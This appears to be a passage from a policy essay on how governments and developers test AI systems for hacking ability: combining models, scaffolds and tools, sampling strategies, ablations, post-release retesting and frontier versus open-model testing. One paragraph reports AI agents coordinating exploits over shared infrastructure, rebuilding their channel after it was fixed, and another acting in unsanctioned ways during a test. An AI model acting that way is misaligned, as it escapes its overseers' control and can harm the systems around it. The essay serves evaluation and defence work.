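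The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 together and published their results four days before the planned release of its weights. This shows that governments can examine an open model while its developer can still hold it back. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who could make 22 attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The average is therefore the wrong figure for a patient attacker, although this network had no defenders and a real one might not allow 22 attempts.

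### Two thousand systems

Evaluators can't test every combination. With 10 models, 20 scaffolds and 10 sets of tools, there are 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 possible systems. Testing each system 10 times on each of 10 tasks would take 200,000 runs. At the roughly $10 per run that AISI paid, this would cost around $2 million.

A large developer could afford that, but the labour is harder to find. If each of the 2,000 systems takes half a day to get working, setup alone would take one engineer 1,000 working days, or more than four years. The EU code considers 20 working days long enough for most evaluations, and meeting that limit would mean finishing 100 systems a day.

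The true number is also larger because attackers can use more than one model. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker at hacking than GLM-5.1 but approached problems differently, so the two together covered more test scenarios than either did alone. Ten models can work singly or in 45 pairs, which raises the total from 2,000 to 11,000 systems. Each new scaffold would then add 550.

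Running so many agents is itself dangerous, because they need hacking tools and few safeguards. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI's agents used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated the channel they used to coordinate. AISI has also reported that an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during a routine hacking test. Evaluators therefore have good reason to test only a few systems and contain them well.

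Random sampling is the simplest way to choose which systems to test, but it is better for estimating how dangerous the average system is than for finding the most dangerous ones. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 systems are dangerous. A random sample of 100 would miss all 20 about 36 per cent of the time, and evaluators would need to test about 280 systems to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one system is dangerous, a sample of 100 has a 5 per cent chance of including it.

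A search in stages works better if the quality of each part depends little on what it is combined with. Evaluators could try all 10 models in one scaffold with one set of tools, put the best three in all 20 scaffolds, and then test the best five of those pairings with all 10 sets of tools. This requires testing 112 systems, less than 6 per cent of the 2,000 possible combinations.

Evaluators could drop a strong model because it does badly in the starting scaffold. This could easily happen, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored half as high in a general-purpose scaffold as in one made for the task. Starting with two very different scaffolds would make this mistake less likely and add only 10 systems. Testing a few random combinations would also help, because evaluators' guesses about what works may be wrong in the same way each time.

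Evaluators can save more by stopping tests early. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that stops testing once a result is precise or stable enough. For example, if a system fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate is very unlikely to be above 14 per cent. The evaluator can then spend the remaining budget on systems that sometimes succeed, unless even a small chance of success would be serious.

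Evaluations should test both the most popular combination of components, to measure what attackers can do now, and the strongest, to measure what they could do with better components. These can differ: attackers using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek models, although stronger ones existed.

### Finding the part that matters

Once evaluators find a dangerous system, they can remove or replace one part at a time to see what it depends on. An invented example shows how the results might look:

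| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All parts | 60% |
| Without the memory | 55% |
| Without the tool that checks results | 25% |
| With a weaker model | 10% |

The loss is only 5 points for the memory, but 35 for the checking tool and 50 for the model. These losses total 90 points, although the system had only 60 to lose, because a good model and the checks are each of limited use without the other. The 50-point loss for the model therefore does not mean that everything else contributes only 10 points.

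Removing parts one at a time can also hide the importance of parts that do the same job. A system with two scanning tools may work just as well when either one is removed but fail when both are. An evaluator who only removed them separately would conclude that scanning didn't matter. For a system with six parts, testing it whole, without each part and without each pair takes 22 tests (1 + 6 + 15), compared with 64 for every possible subset.

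Success rates alone don't show which failures someone could fix with more work. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI also increasingly reads the records of what its agents did. If an agent fails because it misreads a tool's output, an attacker might fix that in an afternoon, but an attacker whose agent can't work out how to exploit a flaw probably has to wait for a better model.

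An important component is a good place for a safeguard only if attackers can't easily replace it. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI weakens. A company that runs a closed model can block some uses of it, but removing a scaffold from the internet achieves much less, as ARTEX's developer discovered.

### Testing again after release

The EU code requires developers to update their safety reports when a model gains access to new tools, when people start using it differently, or when a serious incident involves it or a similar model. For a company's most capable models, it generally requires an update at least every six months. Six months is a reasonable default, but the release of new components is a better signal for retesting than a fixed schedule, since criminals were using ARTEX within about a month of its publication.

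Developers also have to monitor models after release. The code suggests searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. When a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Developers of open-weight models will often not learn that their model was involved unless the security companies and agencies that investigate intrusions tell them.

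Those investigators already publish what evaluators need. Google described the combination of HexStrike and Graphiti in May 2026, and any evaluator could have built something similar in a closed test environment and tried it with several models. Building such tests would be even easier if incident reports routinely named the model, scaffold and tools. The code requires developers to report the model and the chain of events, but does not specifically require them to report the scaffold or tools.

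### The case for concentrating on frontier laboratories

Many people would rather spend scarce testing effort on frontier laboratories, the few companies with the strongest models, where new capabilities usually appear first. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* shows how much warning this can give. A company can also delay a closed model, restrict who uses it or withdraw it later, but nobody can take back an open model after release. Testing before release is therefore most valuable where the results can still change the release decision.

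The evidence on scaffolds indicates that most of an agent's ability comes from its model, so a thorough test of the strongest model in a good scaffold should set a rough ceiling on what weaker models can do in the same scaffold. One such test could replace hundreds of tests of weaker systems. No survey of public components would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened inside a laboratory's own testing programme.

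A test before release can't include parts that don't exist yet. DeepSeek V4 Pro was available in April 2026, three months before ARTEX. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, expects existing models to manage many new tasks without further training, because people give them the means and the instructions. The ceiling from an April test may therefore be too low by July. For closed models, the ceiling is also a poor measure of safety once the strongest models are dangerous without their safeguards, because people will soon remove those safeguards from an open model that reaches the same level a few months later.

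An open system can't be recalled if testing after release finds a problem. Rescorla argues that governments should focus on the downstream effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can always turn to open models. Later tests can help with that by showing defenders what to fix first. The results can also inform the decision to release the next model, or lead the developer of a closed model to block what that model contributes to a combination.

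Both sides can be right because they mostly address different questions. Tests at frontier laboratories are the better guide to the worst single harm and to whether a company should release a model, while tests of assembled open systems better show how many people can already carry out an attack, and how cheaply. According to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive similarly holds that open models may carry more risk but that all powerful models should be tested.

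The two kinds of testing can also share most of their work. If evaluators find a new hacking capability in a closed model in January, AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months suggests that open models could have it between May and August. Evaluators can run the same tasks on each leading open model during those months, using whatever scaffolds attackers have adopted by then. The lag is only a rough guide, because AISI measured it before any open model had matched the large advances of spring 2026, so evaluators should keep testing if open models still fail the tasks in August.
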